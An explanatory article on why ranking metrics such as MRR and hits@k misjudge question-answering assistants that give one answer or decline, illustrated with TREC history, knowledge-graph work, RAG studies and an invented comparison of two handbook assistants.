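# Why ranking metrics such as MRR and hits@k can mislead for assistants that give one answer or none, and how to evaluate such assistants

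## Ranked lists, single answers and declining to answer

Question-answering systems take a question in ordinary language and return an answer, drawing on documents, a database or a language model's training. Some show a ranked list with the most likely item first and leave the choice to the user, as a web search engine does. Others return a single answer or a message that they have none. A chatbot that answers staff questions from a company handbook usually works this way, and so does a voice assistant, since reading ten options aloud would be impractical.

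Researchers have scored ranked lists for decades, mostly with mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and hits@k. A developer comparing two single-answer assistants will often have both scores, because such assistants typically rank candidates internally before showing one. But one assistant can score higher on both measures and still give its users more wrong answers than the other.

### Reciprocal rank, MRR and hits@k

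Suppose a system returns up to five candidate answers to each question, best first, and a marker reads down the list to the first correct one. The position of that item is its rank, and the reciprocal rank is 1 divided by it: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third. A list with no correct item scores 0. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average over all n questions in the test:

MRR = (1/n) × (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

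Here rᵢ is the rank of the first correct item for question i, and the term is 0 where the system returned none. Hits@k ignores the exact position and gives the share of questions with a correct item among the first k:

hits@k = (number of questions with rᵢ ≤ k) / n

Three questions are enough to work both out.

| Question | List returned | Rank of first correct item | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
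| Which river flows through Vienna? | Danube, Rhine, Elbe, Inn, Sava | 1 | 1 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Perth, Brisbane | 3 | 1/3 |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | Jane Austen, Charlotte Brontë, Elizabeth Gaskell, Anne Brontë, Thomas Hardy | none (George Eliot) | 0 |

MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.44. Hits@1 is 1/3, while hits@3 and hits@5 are both 2/3.

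MRR is most sensitive to changes in rank at the top of the list. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* (2026), a paper on predicting missing facts, points out that the score falls by 1/(i(i + 1)) when a correct item slips from position i to position i + 1. Moving Canberra from third place to second would add 1/6 to that question's score, and moving it from second to first would add another 1/2. Hits@3 would stay the same in both cases. The two measures can therefore rank systems differently, and *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) gives an example with MRR and hits@5. This can happen with only two questions. A system with correct items at ranks 1 and 6 has an MRR of 0.58 and a hits@5 of 0.5, while one with correct items at ranks 4 and 5 has an MRR of 0.23 and a hits@5 of 1.

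### How MRR came to question answering

*Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) traces the idea behind MRR to 1968, when the information scientist William Cooper proposed scoring a search by the position of the highest-ranked relevant item. Paul Kantor and Ellen Voorhees later suggested taking the reciprocal of that position, to give more weight to changes near the top and to model an impatient searcher scanning for a single item. They suggested this at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs.

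TREC-8 introduced MRR to question answering in 1999. The organisers' outline of the task, TREC's *Question Answering Track*, specifies 200 fact-based questions with short answers. For each question, a system could return up to five ranked responses, each consisting of a document identifier and a text string of at most 50 or 250 bytes, and the organisers scored the results by MRR. They also ensured that the document collection contained an answer to every question, so participants gained nothing by building a system that could recognise questions it could not answer.

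The organisers knew about this problem. The merits listed on their slide about the metric, TREC's *Reciprocal Rank*, include that the score averages well and can handle a list with no correct answer, which earns 0. The limits include that a question's score can take only six values (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 0) and that a system earns nothing extra for finding several correct answers. The last entry is "no credit for system knowing it doesn't know". A system that returned an empty list because it had found nothing trustworthy scored 0, the same as one that returned five false answers.

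Voorhees and Dawn Tice reviewed the exercise in TREC's *Proceedings* (1999). They found no serious flaws in the method and supported its continued use, but thought the task should be closer to something a real user would want done. TREC later moved to one answer per question.

The participants' own accounts in the same TREC volume show how people read such scores. David Hull reported that the Xerox system had the right 50-byte answer among its five responses for 45% of the questions, which is its hits@5. Kenneth Litkowski reported an overall score of 0.281 for the CL Research system and explained it as a correct sentence in fourth place on average, presumably because 1 divided by 0.281 is about 3.6. But a system that put the correct answer first on 28% of the questions and returned nothing correct on the others would have scored about the same. MRR therefore cannot be converted into a typical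 position or a rate of right answers.

### Why the measures suit a search page

None of this is much of a defect in a search engine, because users check the results themselves. They look at a title and a snippet, decide that the first result is about the wrong thing, and move to the second. Rejecting a bad result takes a glance, perhaps a click, so the system only needs to put a good item somewhere near the top.

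Hits@k and MRR suit different situations in which a user inspects a list of answers. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, note that hits@k suits cases where only the top k entries matter, for instance because a results page has no room for more. *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping* recommends MRR where inspecting each answer takes effort, since every extra item the user has to read lowers the score. Diaz observes that reciprocal rank measures a ranking's utility to the best-served of its possible users, the one who needs a single relevant item and is content with the first. Diaz calls this evaluation optimistic and, in decision-making terms, risk-seeking. This attitude is reasonable when someone will look over the list.

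### Missing facts in knowledge graphs

Researchers also adopted these measures for work on knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (Einstein, bornIn, Ulm). Every large graph has gaps, and the task of filling them is called link prediction or knowledge graph completion.

*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced a model called TransE and set out an influential evaluation protocol, with a ranking procedure taken from earlier work. For each true triple in the test set, they replaced the first entity with every entity in the graph in turn, had the model score the resulting triples, and recorded the correct entity's rank. Then they did the same with the last entity. They reported the mean rank and hits@10. They also added a "filtered" setting, which removes other known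 facts from the list before ranking. For example, if the question is who was born in Ulm, another true native of Ulm should not push Einstein down the list.

On a graph of one million entities, TransE placed the correct entity in the top ten for 34% of test questions. That figure makes sense as a measure of progress, because an editor who fills gaps by hand would find a shortlist of ten from a million useful, even if it left out the correct entity about two times in three.

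Researchers also had a more principled reason to rank. Most knowledge graphs contain only true statements, and a missing fact is not necessarily false, since the curators may not have added it yet. Calculating precision requires known false statements, which are not available here. Researchers can label random unknown triples as false, but this biases the classification measures computed from them. Hoyt and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, partly for this reason, a decade of research on these models had relied almost exclusively on hits@k, mean rank and MRR. *Approximate Answering of Graph Queries* (Cochez, Alivanistos and colleagues, 2023) describes the same shift from precision and recall to ranks in papers on link prediction. It adds that some applications cannot use a ranking and need a definite set of answers. Rank measures were still the common choice in 2026.

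The protocol has a limitation much like the one at TREC-8. Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion* that it derives its questions from true facts, so every question has a known answer. Their example is DistMult, a model whose formula always gives a triple and its reverse the same score. If DistMult rates (Herbert Simon, nominatedFor, Nobel Prize) highly, it rates the nonsensical (Nobel Prize, nominatedFor, Herbert Simon) just as highly. No test question covers the reversed triple, so the error does not affect the model's evaluation result. Wang and colleagues thought this acceptable for question answering because they assumed that people ask only sensible questions. That assumption is unsafe for an assistant open to the public, or even to a company's own staff, because people ask about policies that do not exist and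 products the company never made.

### One answer or none

An *answer-or-decline assistant* gives the user exactly one answer or says it has none. Designs differ a good deal, but most follow roughly this sequence:

1. The system searches its sources and gathers candidates, which may be passages, database entries or answers that a language model has drafted.
2. It gives each candidate a score.
3. It keeps the top candidate and drops the rest.
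4. It compares its *confidence* in that candidate, expressed as a number, with a fixed *threshold*.
5. If the confidence reaches the threshold, the system shows the answer. If not, it *declines*.

Researchers also call declining to answer "abstaining" or "rejecting", or "returning NIL" when the task is to match a name to a database entry. The system may use the score from step 2 as its confidence, or calculate confidence separately. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes the dominant method for language models as estimating how uncertain the generated answer is and applying a threshold to that single estimate. The estimate might come from the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer, or from sampling several answers to the same question and measuring how much their meanings differ.

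The assistant differs from a search page at step 3. If the correct answer is ranked second among the candidates, the user doesn't see it.

To judge such a system, an evaluator also has to know whether each question is answerable. A question is *answerable* if the sources the system may use contain a correct answer, and *unanswerable* if they do not. For example, if an assistant answers from a handbook that covers only Porto, the question of how many days of leave a new father gets in the Lisbon office is unanswerable, even if someone in Lisbon knows the answer. Combining the two kinds of question with what the system does gives five outcomes. The last two columns of the table show the reciprocal rank for each outcome, depending on whether the evaluator scores the full list of candidates from step 2 or only what the user sees.

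| Question | System's response | What the user gets | Reciprocal rank, full list | Reciprocal rank, displayed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answers rightly | A correct answer | 1 | 1 |
| Answerable | Answers wrongly | A false answer | 1/2 at most | 0 |
| Answerable | Declines | No answer, though one existed | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | Answers | A false answer | 0, or question not in the test | 0, or question not in the test |
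| Unanswerable | Declines | A correct report that there is no answer | 0, or question not in the test | 0, or question not in the test |

Published schemes use similar tables, often with fewer cells. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024), which tests language models on multiple-choice questions with an "I don't know" option, counts both a wrong choice on an answerable question and any choice on an unanswerable one as false positives. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) sorts responses into correct answers, errors, justified abstentions and missed abstentions. Merging cells is harmless for some purposes, but the two kinds of false answer have different remedies. Better ranking can correct a wrong answer to an answerable question, but an unanswerable question has no right answer to rank higher, so the assistant should decline. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* found that confidence alone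 barely distinguishes the two kinds of false answer, although it ranks correct answers above both.

MRR reliably distinguishes only one of the five outcomes, the right answer. When MRR is computed on the full list, it does not depend on the threshold, because the candidates are in the same order whether or not the system answers. A false answer can earn half a point if the correct candidate is ranked second, although the user never saw that candidate. When MRR is computed on the displayed answer alone, it equals hits@1, which is the share of questions the system answered correctly. Every other outcome scores 0, so a false answer counts the same as declining to answer.

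Suppose that, for the three questions from earlier, the system's confidence is 0.94 in the Danube, 0.62 in Sydney and 0.31 in Jane Austen. With a threshold of 0.5, it answers the first question correctly, wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and declines the third. With a threshold of 0.7, it still names the Danube but declines the other two. MRR is the same at both thresholds, 0.44 on the full lists and 0.33 on the displayed answers, even though the higher threshold removes the false answer.

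## How a ranking metric picks the wrong system

MRR is the same at every threshold, so comparing two assistants by MRR doesn't show how well either one declines. In the following invented example, systems A and B answer staff questions from the same company handbook. The test has 1,000 questions, and the handbook answers 700 of them. For each question, a system ranks three candidate answers, then either shows the first one or declines.

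On the 700 answerable questions, the rankings look like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct item at rank 1 | 420 | 406 |
| Correct item at rank 2 | 140 | 84 |
| Correct item at rank 3 | 60 | 30 |
| Correct item not among the three | 80 | 180 |
| MRR | 0.729 | 0.654 |
| Hits@1 | 0.600 | 0.580 |
| Hits@3 | 0.886 | 0.743 |

The evaluator computes all three scores over only the answerable questions, which is common practice. For example, A's MRR is (420 + 140/2 + 60/3)/700, or 510/700. A scores highest on all three measures.

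With each system's threshold in place, users get the following from the full 1,000 questions:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 410 | 380 |
| Wrong answers to answerable questions | 250 | 80 |
| Wrong answers to unanswerable questions | 240 | 40 |
| Answerable questions declined | 40 | 240 |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 60 | 260 |

More than half of A's 900 answers are wrong (490), compared with about a quarter of B's 500 (120). A's users get 30 more right answers than B's users, but also 370 more wrong ones.

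B's caution has a drawback too, since it declines 240 questions whose answers are in the handbook. People who check every answer against the handbook anyway might prefer A. Part of the gap also comes from where the developers set the thresholds, and a later section compares the two systems at other settings. But a developer who saw only MRR, hits@1 and hits@3 would see A as the better system and would not know that choosing between them involves a trade-off.

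### Credit for answers nobody sees

A has 200 near misses, questions on which the correct item ranks second or third, and they contribute 90 of its 510 points. B has 114, which contribute 52 of its 458 points. A leads by 52 points overall, and 38 of those, nearly three quarters, come from items that no user saw.

At least 170 of A's 200 near misses gave the user a wrong answer while raising A's MRR. A's top candidate is wrong on 280 answerable questions, and A declines only 30 of those, so it declines at most 30 of the near misses.

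This also distorts development. If A's engineers moved all 60 third-place items up to second, MRR would rise by 60 × 1/6 = 10 points out of 700. Putting the correct item first on ten questions where A had missed it altogether would raise MRR by the same amount, but users would notice only this second improvement.

Hits@3 makes the problem worse by giving full credit when the correct item ranks second or third, where the user never sees it. Hits@1 gives no credit in those cases, and A's lead shrinks from 0.143 to 0.020. A keeps a small lead because it puts the correct item first slightly more often. Hits@1 is only a partial remedy, because it still leaves out A's 490 wrong answers.

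### Questions with no answer

Almost half of A's wrong answers (240) are replies to questions the handbook does not cover. None of these affected the scores, because the evaluator had dropped all 300 unanswerable questions before scoring.

Keeping those questions but scoring each one 0 for every system would not change the order of the systems. A's MRR would become 510/1,000, or 0.510, and B's would become 0.458. Both are 0.7 times their old values. Any other system's MRR would fall by the same factor, because the sum of reciprocal ranks stays the same while the number of questions grows.

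Either practice encourages guessing, since a wrong answer scores no lower than a decline. If a developer tunes the threshold to maximise the MRR of displayed answers, the best setting is so low that the system always answers, because any candidate that might be right raises the expected score. If A never declined, this score would rise, even though A would give 90 more wrong answers and only 10 more right ones.

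Evaluators still drop unanswerable questions when they measure retrieval. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 666 conversations, designed partly to include more questions without an answer. It tested search components only on the 468 questions that were at least partially answerable. This is reasonable for a search component, because the other questions have no correct passage to find, but the resulting score does not measure the quality of a whole assistant.

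SemEval-2026 Task 8 shows how far apart retrieval scores and answer quality can be. Teams had to answer questions in the middle of a conversation, using passages from a document collection. According to *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), one team's account, the organisers scored retrieval only on the answerable questions. They used nDCG@5, which gives credit for relevant passages among the first five, with less credit further down. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports that its team came second of 38 on retrieval, but 23rd of 26 and 20th of 29 on the two tasks that scored written responses. The team attributed this mainly to having no explicit way of handling unanswerable questions.

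A ranking metric can give credit for declining if systems may list "NIL", meaning no answer, as one of the candidates. Sakai (2004), in *New Performance Metrics based on Multigrade Relevance*, pointed out that TREC's 2001 evaluation rewarded NIL anywhere in the list. A system could put NIL last of five every time and get 1/5 of a point on each unanswerable question, even though its top item was a false answer. Sakai's own scoring accepted NIL only in first place.

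Sakai's stricter rule would put B ahead if it were applied to what users see. A would be right on 470 of the 1,000 questions, counting its 60 justified declines, and B on 640. But the rule gives 0 for either a wrong answer or a decline when a question is answerable, so A's 250 wrong answers to such questions would lower its score no more than 250 declines would.

### Scores that are not comparable between questions

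A single threshold for all questions works only if a given confidence means roughly the same thing from one question to the next, and ranking metrics don't measure whether it does.

Suppose a system scores the candidates for one question as s₁, …, sₘ, uses the highest score as its confidence, and answers if that score is at least t. Now add a constant c to every score for that question.

1. For any candidates i and j, (sᵢ + c) − (sⱼ + c) = sᵢ − sⱼ, so the order of the candidates and the reciprocal rank do not change.
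2. The highest score becomes max(s) + c, so the system answers if c ≥ t − max(s) and declines if c is smaller.

The constant can differ from question to question. Suitable constants could make the system answer any chosen set of questions and decline the rest, without changing its MRR or hits@k. MRR therefore does not measure whether confidence is comparable between questions.

Here are two questions for a handbook that covers Porto but not Lisbon. The threshold is 5, and the first candidate for the Porto question is correct.

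| Question | Original scores | Response | Shifted scores | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many days of leave does a new father get in Porto? | 7, 4, 2 | Right answer | 4, 1, −1 | Declines |
| How many days of leave does a new father get in Lisbon? | 4, 3, 1 | Declines | 7, 6, 4 | False answer |

The shifted scores are 3 lower for Porto and 3 higher for Lisbon. Each list keeps its order, but the system now makes the wrong decision both times. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to let the Porto answer through also lets the Lisbon answer through. If all scores had shifted by the same amount, the developer could have fixed the decisions by moving the threshold by that amount.

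Shifts like this are possible in practice because of how engineers train ranking models. Yan, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Scale Calibration of Deep Ranking Models*, showed that several popular training objectives depend only on differences between scores. One of them, called RankNet, looks at pairs in which item i should stand above item j, and adds this penalty for each:

−ln( exp(sᵢ − sⱼ) / (1 + exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)) )

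Adding the same constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so training does not control their overall level. When Yan and colleagues trained models with three such objectives on a public dataset, the average score drifted steadily away from zero during training. Simpler objectives that compare each score with its own label, relevant or not, avoid this problem but may produce worse rankings.

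Yan and colleagues needed both good rankings and meaningful scores, because Google's advertising auctions use the predicted chance of a click to set prices. One of their solutions was to add an imaginary candidate with a fixed score of 0 to every list during training. Shifting all the real candidates' scores by the same amount then changes their distance from 0, so the training objective now changes too.

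The models that search for passages can have the same weakness. Many of them, known as dense retrievers, turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers and score how closely the lists match. *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search* (2023) notes that the distribution of these scores varies between questions, even for a single model. As a result, no single cut-off can be used across questions to rule out passages that are probably irrelevant.

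In *Ranking vs. Classifying*, Speranskaya, Schmitt and Roth (2021) measured this problem in knowledge graph completion. They built a test in which half the queries had no answer. Some of these had lost their answers because the correct entities were removed from the graph, and others were nonsensical, such as a request for the capital of Albert Einstein. Each model returned every entity that scored above a threshold, so it could give several answers or none. The researchers scored the results by F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are returned. They also computed MRR, leaving out the queries with no answer.

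Two of the models, TransE and ComplEx, tied on MRR at 0.293. With one threshold for all queries, TransE had an F1 of 0.108 and ComplEx 0.021. When Speranskaya and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each relation, such as "has profession" or "has currency", ComplEx's F1 rose to 0.190 and TransE's to 0.159, although the rankings had not changed. ComplEx had done badly with a single threshold because its scores were on different scales for different relations.

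Separate thresholds can correct a shift only if a whole group of questions shares it, and an assistant's questions rarely fall into such groups. "WikiQA: A Challenge Dataset for Open-Domain Question Answering" shows the effect of question-level shifts on real search-engine questions with candidate sentences from Wikipedia, as the next section describes.

System B does well because its confidence scores are comparable across questions. It declines only 26 of the 406 questions on which its top candidate is correct, but 214 of the 294 answerable questions on which its top candidate is wrong and 260 of the 300 unanswerable ones. At its own threshold, System A declines 10 of 420, 30 of 280 and 60 of 300 in the corresponding groups.

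### Where ranking metrics are the right choice

If the handbook tool listed its three candidates, A would be the better system. Staff would find the correct item for 620 of the answerable questions, compared with 520 for B, and could reject the other items themselves.

In 2004, Sakai, then at Toshiba, defended ranked lists, arguing that a short list is perfectly acceptable in some applications, for instance where finding the answer somewhere in the list matters most. TREC had moved to single answers two years earlier, and a European evaluation series was just making the same change.

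Sakai's other main argument was statistical. Scoring only the first answer discards most of a system's output. A very good system that was unlucky enough to put the correct answer second on every question would count as "complete rubbish". Evaluators can guard against this by using more questions, but writing them and marking the answers is laborious.

For example, system A leads system B by 0.020 on hits@1, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation between samples of questions) of about 0.026, so the lead could easily be due to chance. Its lead on MRR is 0.074, with a standard error of about 0.021, which is hard to attribute to chance. These standard errors assume that the two systems' results are independent, and a paired comparison on the same questions would give somewhat different ones.

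Ranked lists carry more statistical information, but only about the order of the candidates. To learn how often each system misleads its users, an evaluator has to count wrong answers. 1,000 questions are plenty for that here, because the systems differ by 37 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.

Sakai also criticised the new one-answer evaluation. TREC's 2002 score was meant to measure whether a system could judge when its answers were right, but Sakai objected that it measured only whether the system was more confident about one question than another. Two systems had received nearly identical scores although one had answered 28 more questions. This is a good argument for a better measure of confidence, but reciprocal rank is not one. Sakai's own question-answering system could not detect questions without an answer, and Sakai tested it only on the 195 questions that had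 one.

#### Collecting candidates for a later stage

Many systems search in two stages. A fast method picks 50 or 100 candidates from a large collection, and a slower, more accurate one reorders them. Ranking metrics suit the first stage because nobody sees its top result directly, and the correct item mainly needs to be somewhere in the shortlist.

Tatar and Şener (2026), in *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, tested this arrangement on 300 scientific claims and a collection of 5,183 documents. They note that the second stage cannot recover a document the first has missed, so the share of relevant documents that reach the shortlist limits the final result. With shortlists of 50, reordering raised nDCG@10 from 0.641 to 0.754 with one commercial model and 0.780 with another. Doubling the shortlists to 100 brought in more relevant documents and roughly doubled the cost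 of scoring, but barely changed the final rankings.

System A would make the better first stage for a new assistant because a perfect second stage could get 620 questions right from A's candidates and only 520 from B's. The assistant would still need a reliable way to decline to answer.

#### Passages for a language model to read

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages and a language model writes an answer from them. The user sees only one answer, as with A and B, but the model usually reads several passages. If the correct passage is ranked third, the model can still use it, so giving credit for lower ranks makes sense.

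Better search tends to produce better answers. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2025) compared BM25, a traditional method that matches words, with a stronger neural ranker. Across 6,980 questions, giving a model five passages improved its answers over those written without passages by an average of 6.2% with BM25 and 9.4% with the neural ranker. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the same language model had average answer scores of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.48 with three different search methods.

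The relationship is much weaker for individual questions. Tian and colleagues found only a small positive correlation between nDCG and the usefulness of the passages, and it shrank as the model received more passages. They found that some highly relevant sets of passages led to poor answers, but found no case where irrelevant passages brought large gains.

Whether a ranking metric picks the wrong system also depends on what the system does after searching. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) combined 15 search methods with several report-writing systems and measured each report's coverage, meaning how many of the expected facts it contained. When a system searched once and then wrote, the correlation between a search method's average nDCG and the reports' average coverage was 0.85. When a system kept searching to fill gaps, the correlation was only 0.23, presumably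 because later searches made up for a poor first one. Measures of how many different facts the passages covered were often better predictors than relevance measures, especially for complex requests. However, these were long reports, and a short factual answer may need only one good passage.

In other cases, search quality hardly affects the answers. *ANN Search* (2026) tests approximate search, which saves time but misses some of the closest matches. On three question sets, answer quality barely changed as the search missed more of them. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found a correlation of nearly 0.7 between one retrieval measure and people's ratings of the answers, but its authors doubted that the measure's ability to pick out relevant documents could fully explain such a strong correlation.

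Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, tested MRR with six language models and five question sets. For each question, they assembled ten sets of five passages and had the model answer from each set, with instructions to decline if the passages were insufficient. They ranked the passage sets by outcome, with right answers first, then declines, then wrong answers, and compared that ranking with the ranking by MRR. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.75, depending on the model and the questions. The share of relevant passages, which ignores their order, predicted the outcome better than MRR did in all 30 combinations of model and question set.

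Ranking metrics can lead to the wrong choice of system partly because they treat all irrelevant passages alike. A person can skip a bad search result, but a language model may take its answer from a passage that is on topic but doesn't contain the answer. Trappolini and colleagues gave models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages were highly distracting than when they were mildly distracting, although the standard ranking metrics score both cases the same.

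Better search may make this worse. *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that more advanced search methods bring more distracting passages to the top, along with the relevant ones. But *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) cites evidence that distracting passages often do less harm to recent language models, though not always, and leaves such passages out of its proposed measure for that reason.

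Trappolini and colleagues also tested the best possible ranking. From 25 retrieved passages per question, they selected five, always taking relevant ones first. The models still answered between 9% and 18% of the questions wrongly. When they filled the places not taken by relevant passages with the least distracting ones, wrong answers fell to between 3% and 11%. For the largest model, Llama 70B, wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, while declines rose from 12.1% to 16.7% and right answers from 78.4% to 80.2%. MRR and hits@5 would be identical for the two selections, since both put a relevant passage first whenever the search had found one.

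## Evidence from systems scored both ways

Systems A and B are invented, but researchers have also scored real systems both by rank and by whether they answered when they should have. Most of these experiments are 5 to 25 years old and used far weaker systems than today's, so they are better evidence about the measures than about how often a current assistant is wrong.

### Search questions with no answer on the page

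Yang, Yih and Meek (2015) built the WIKIQA dataset from questions that people typed into Bing in 2010 and 2011. They paired each question with a Wikipedia page that searchers had clicked on, and used the sentences of the page's opening summary as candidate answers. Paid online workers marked the sentences that answered the question. For 1,805 of the 3,047 questions, none of the candidates was correct. The answer may have been further down the page, but for a system that saw only the summary, the best response was to decline.

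Yang and colleagues first compared seven ranking methods by MRR, leaving out the questions with no correct sentence. The best was a neural network combined with two counts of the words that a question and a sentence share. It had an MRR of 0.6652.

They then gave this model a harder task, which they named *answer triggering*. The system had to return its top sentence if that sentence scored above a threshold, and nothing otherwise. They set the threshold on a separate group of questions. Precision, the share of returned answers that were correct, was 26.09%. Recall, the share of answerable questions that the system answered correctly, was 37.04%. F1, which combines the two, was 30.61.

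F1 and MRR are on different scales, so the drop from 0.67 to 0.31 means little by itself. The number of wrong answers is more informative, and we can calculate it from the published percentages. The test set had 633 questions, of which 243 were answerable. A recall of 37.04% means 90 right answers, and a precision of 26.09% means the system gave 345 answers, so 255 were wrong. The system got 90 of the 243 answerable questions right, so at most 153 of the wrong answers were to answerable questions. At least 102 were therefore to questions with no answer, which the MRR of 0.6652 does not cover.

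Yang and colleagues also tested the model with three extra inputs: the lengths of the question and the candidate sentence, and the class of the question, such as whether it asks for a person or a number. The table converts their percentages into numbers of answers in the same way.

| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 255 | 30.61 |
| With question length | 92 | 237 | 32.17 |
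| With sentence length | 92 | 260 | 30.92 |
| With question class | 81 | 210 | 30.34 |
| With all three | 87 | 220 | 31.64 |

A question's length is the same for all its candidates, so adding it as a feature shifts their scores together and leaves MRR unchanged. Here it moved enough top scores across the threshold to give two more right answers and 18 fewer wrong ones. A developer who selected features by MRR would have seen no benefit from question length and might have dropped it.

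Question class couldn't affect MRR either, and it changed the system's behaviour even more. It removed 45 wrong answers but also nine right ones, a trade many users would welcome even though F1 fell slightly.

The benefit of question length was small and did not carry over to a better model. Zhao, Su and colleagues (2017), in *An End-to-End Deep Framework for Answer Triggering with a Novel Group-Level Objective*, trained a network directly on the decision to answer or decline, with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their training objective penalised three kinds of error:

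1. The question has no correct candidate, but the highest score is not safely below 0.5.
2. The question has a correct candidate, but the best correct one does not score safely above 0.5.
3. An incorrect candidate scores higher than the best correct one, or comes too close to it.

Only the third is a ranking error. The full system reached an F1 of 43.27, against 36.65 for the best earlier system. Adding question length lowered F1 slightly, to 42.45, possibly because the new network already captured the same information. When Zhao and colleagues applied their objective to the type of network Yang and colleagues had used, F1 rose from 32.17 to 35.03, so the objective helped even without the new network.

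Ranking still mattered. With a simpler objective that did not explicitly penalise the third error, the best F1 was 35.07. Zhao and colleagues also tried using two existing algorithms to decide whether a question had an answer before choosing an answer, but both classified every question as having none.

The best system of 2017 had a higher F1 than the best system of 2015, but it also gave users more wrong answers. By the same arithmetic as before, it gave about 148 right answers and 293 wrong ones, against 92 and 237 for the 2015 system. It answered more questions, and a larger share of its answers were right.

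Questions without an answer were unusual in this line of research. Yang and colleagues report that the standard dataset for choosing answer sentences, made up of TREC questions, left them out by design. Some later researchers also removed questions whose candidates were all correct or all incorrect. *Question Answering (State of the art)*, a list of results hosted by the Association for Computational Linguistics, calls this the "clean" version of the data. It has 68 test questions, while the "raw" version has 100. According to the list, scores on the two versions are not comparable. One method from 2016 has an MRR of 0.834 on the raw version and 0.877 on the clean one.

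By 2020 the best MRR on the raw version was 0.980. With 100 questions, an MRR that high means at most two questions scored 0. So either the raw version had almost no unanswerable questions or the researchers left them out of the average. Either way, a near-perfect score on this list is almost no evidence of whether a system can decline to answer.

### NIL in the TREC 2001 lists

TREC's 2001 evaluation included unanswerable questions. According to NIST's *Main Task* (2002), the organisers removed eight questions before scoring. Of the remaining 492, 443 had a known answer in the document collection and 49 did not. For those 49, the organisers accepted "NIL" as the correct response.

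Systems could put NIL anywhere among their five responses, which allowed the trick that Sakai criticised: always putting it last. Liu, Moffat and colleagues (2016), in *Quit While Ahead*, examined the 47 submissions that were still available and found two that did exactly this. The most they could gain in MRR was

(49 × 1/5) / 492 = 9.8 / 492 ≈ 0.02.

Putting NIL in fifth place displaced the fifth candidate, which would have scored a fifth of a point whenever it was the first correct one in the list. The change therefore raises the total score as long as fewer than 49 of the 443 answerable questions would have had their first correct answer in fifth place. A gain of 0.02 is modest, but a system can get it without being able to recognise an unanswerable question. A program that returned NIL for every question would have had an MRR of 49/492, or 0.10.

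Liu and colleagues proposed a repair that treats the length of the list as part of the response. They add an imaginary *terminal item* after the last real one, to mark the point where the system chose to stop. If the question has no answer, the terminal item counts as fully correct. If it has answers, the terminal item is worth the share of them that the list already contains. For reciprocal rank, this gives three cases for a list of d items:

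- If the first correct item is at rank r, the score is 1/r, as before.
- If the question has an answer but the list does not contain it, the score is 0, as before.
- If the question has no answer, the score is 1/(d + 1).

On an unanswerable question, an empty list now scores 1, a list with one false answer scores 1/2, and a list with five false answers scores 1/6. A system therefore gets credit for stopping early when it has no useful answer to add.

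To apply this to the TREC submissions, Liu and colleagues treated NIL as the end of the list and discarded everything after it. This removes the incentive to put NIL first and real candidates after it, because the list now counts as empty and scores 0 on every answerable question. The incentive to put NIL fifth remains, because the list then has four items and still scores 1/(4 + 1) = 1/5 on an unanswerable question.

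Liu and colleagues then ranked the 47 systems by the old and new versions of mean reciprocal rank. The two orders were almost the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.960, where 1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones. This means that about 22 of the 1,081 pairs of systems changed places. In one of these pairs, one system overtook a rival with a slightly higher original score because it cut its lists short often and at the right times. The ranking by average precision, which takes account of all the correct items in a list, changed more, with a tau of 0.870.

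This is evidence against the concern about MRR. An evaluator might reasonably keep the simpler measure if it puts systems in nearly the same order as one that rewards stopping.

However, most of the lists had to get the same score under both versions. About 16,000 of the 23,124 lists had five items and no NIL, and Liu and colleagues scored those the old way because they could not tell whether the list was meant to end there. Lists that ended in NIL also got the same score under both versions. The scores could differ only if a system put a correct answer after NIL or returned a short list without NIL for an unanswerable question. Liu and colleagues had expected close agreement, partly because only a minority of the lists contained NIL.

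Both versions also gave credit for correct answers in second to fifth place, which an answer-or-decline assistant would never show. And only 10% of the questions were unanswerable, a proportion that can change the result. Suppose an evaluator applies the new score to what systems A and B show their users. A right answer or a justified decline scores 1, a false answer to an unanswerable question scores 1/2, and everything else scores 0:

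- A: (410 + 60 + 240/2) / 1,000 = 0.590
- B: (380 + 260 + 40/2) / 1,000 = 0.660

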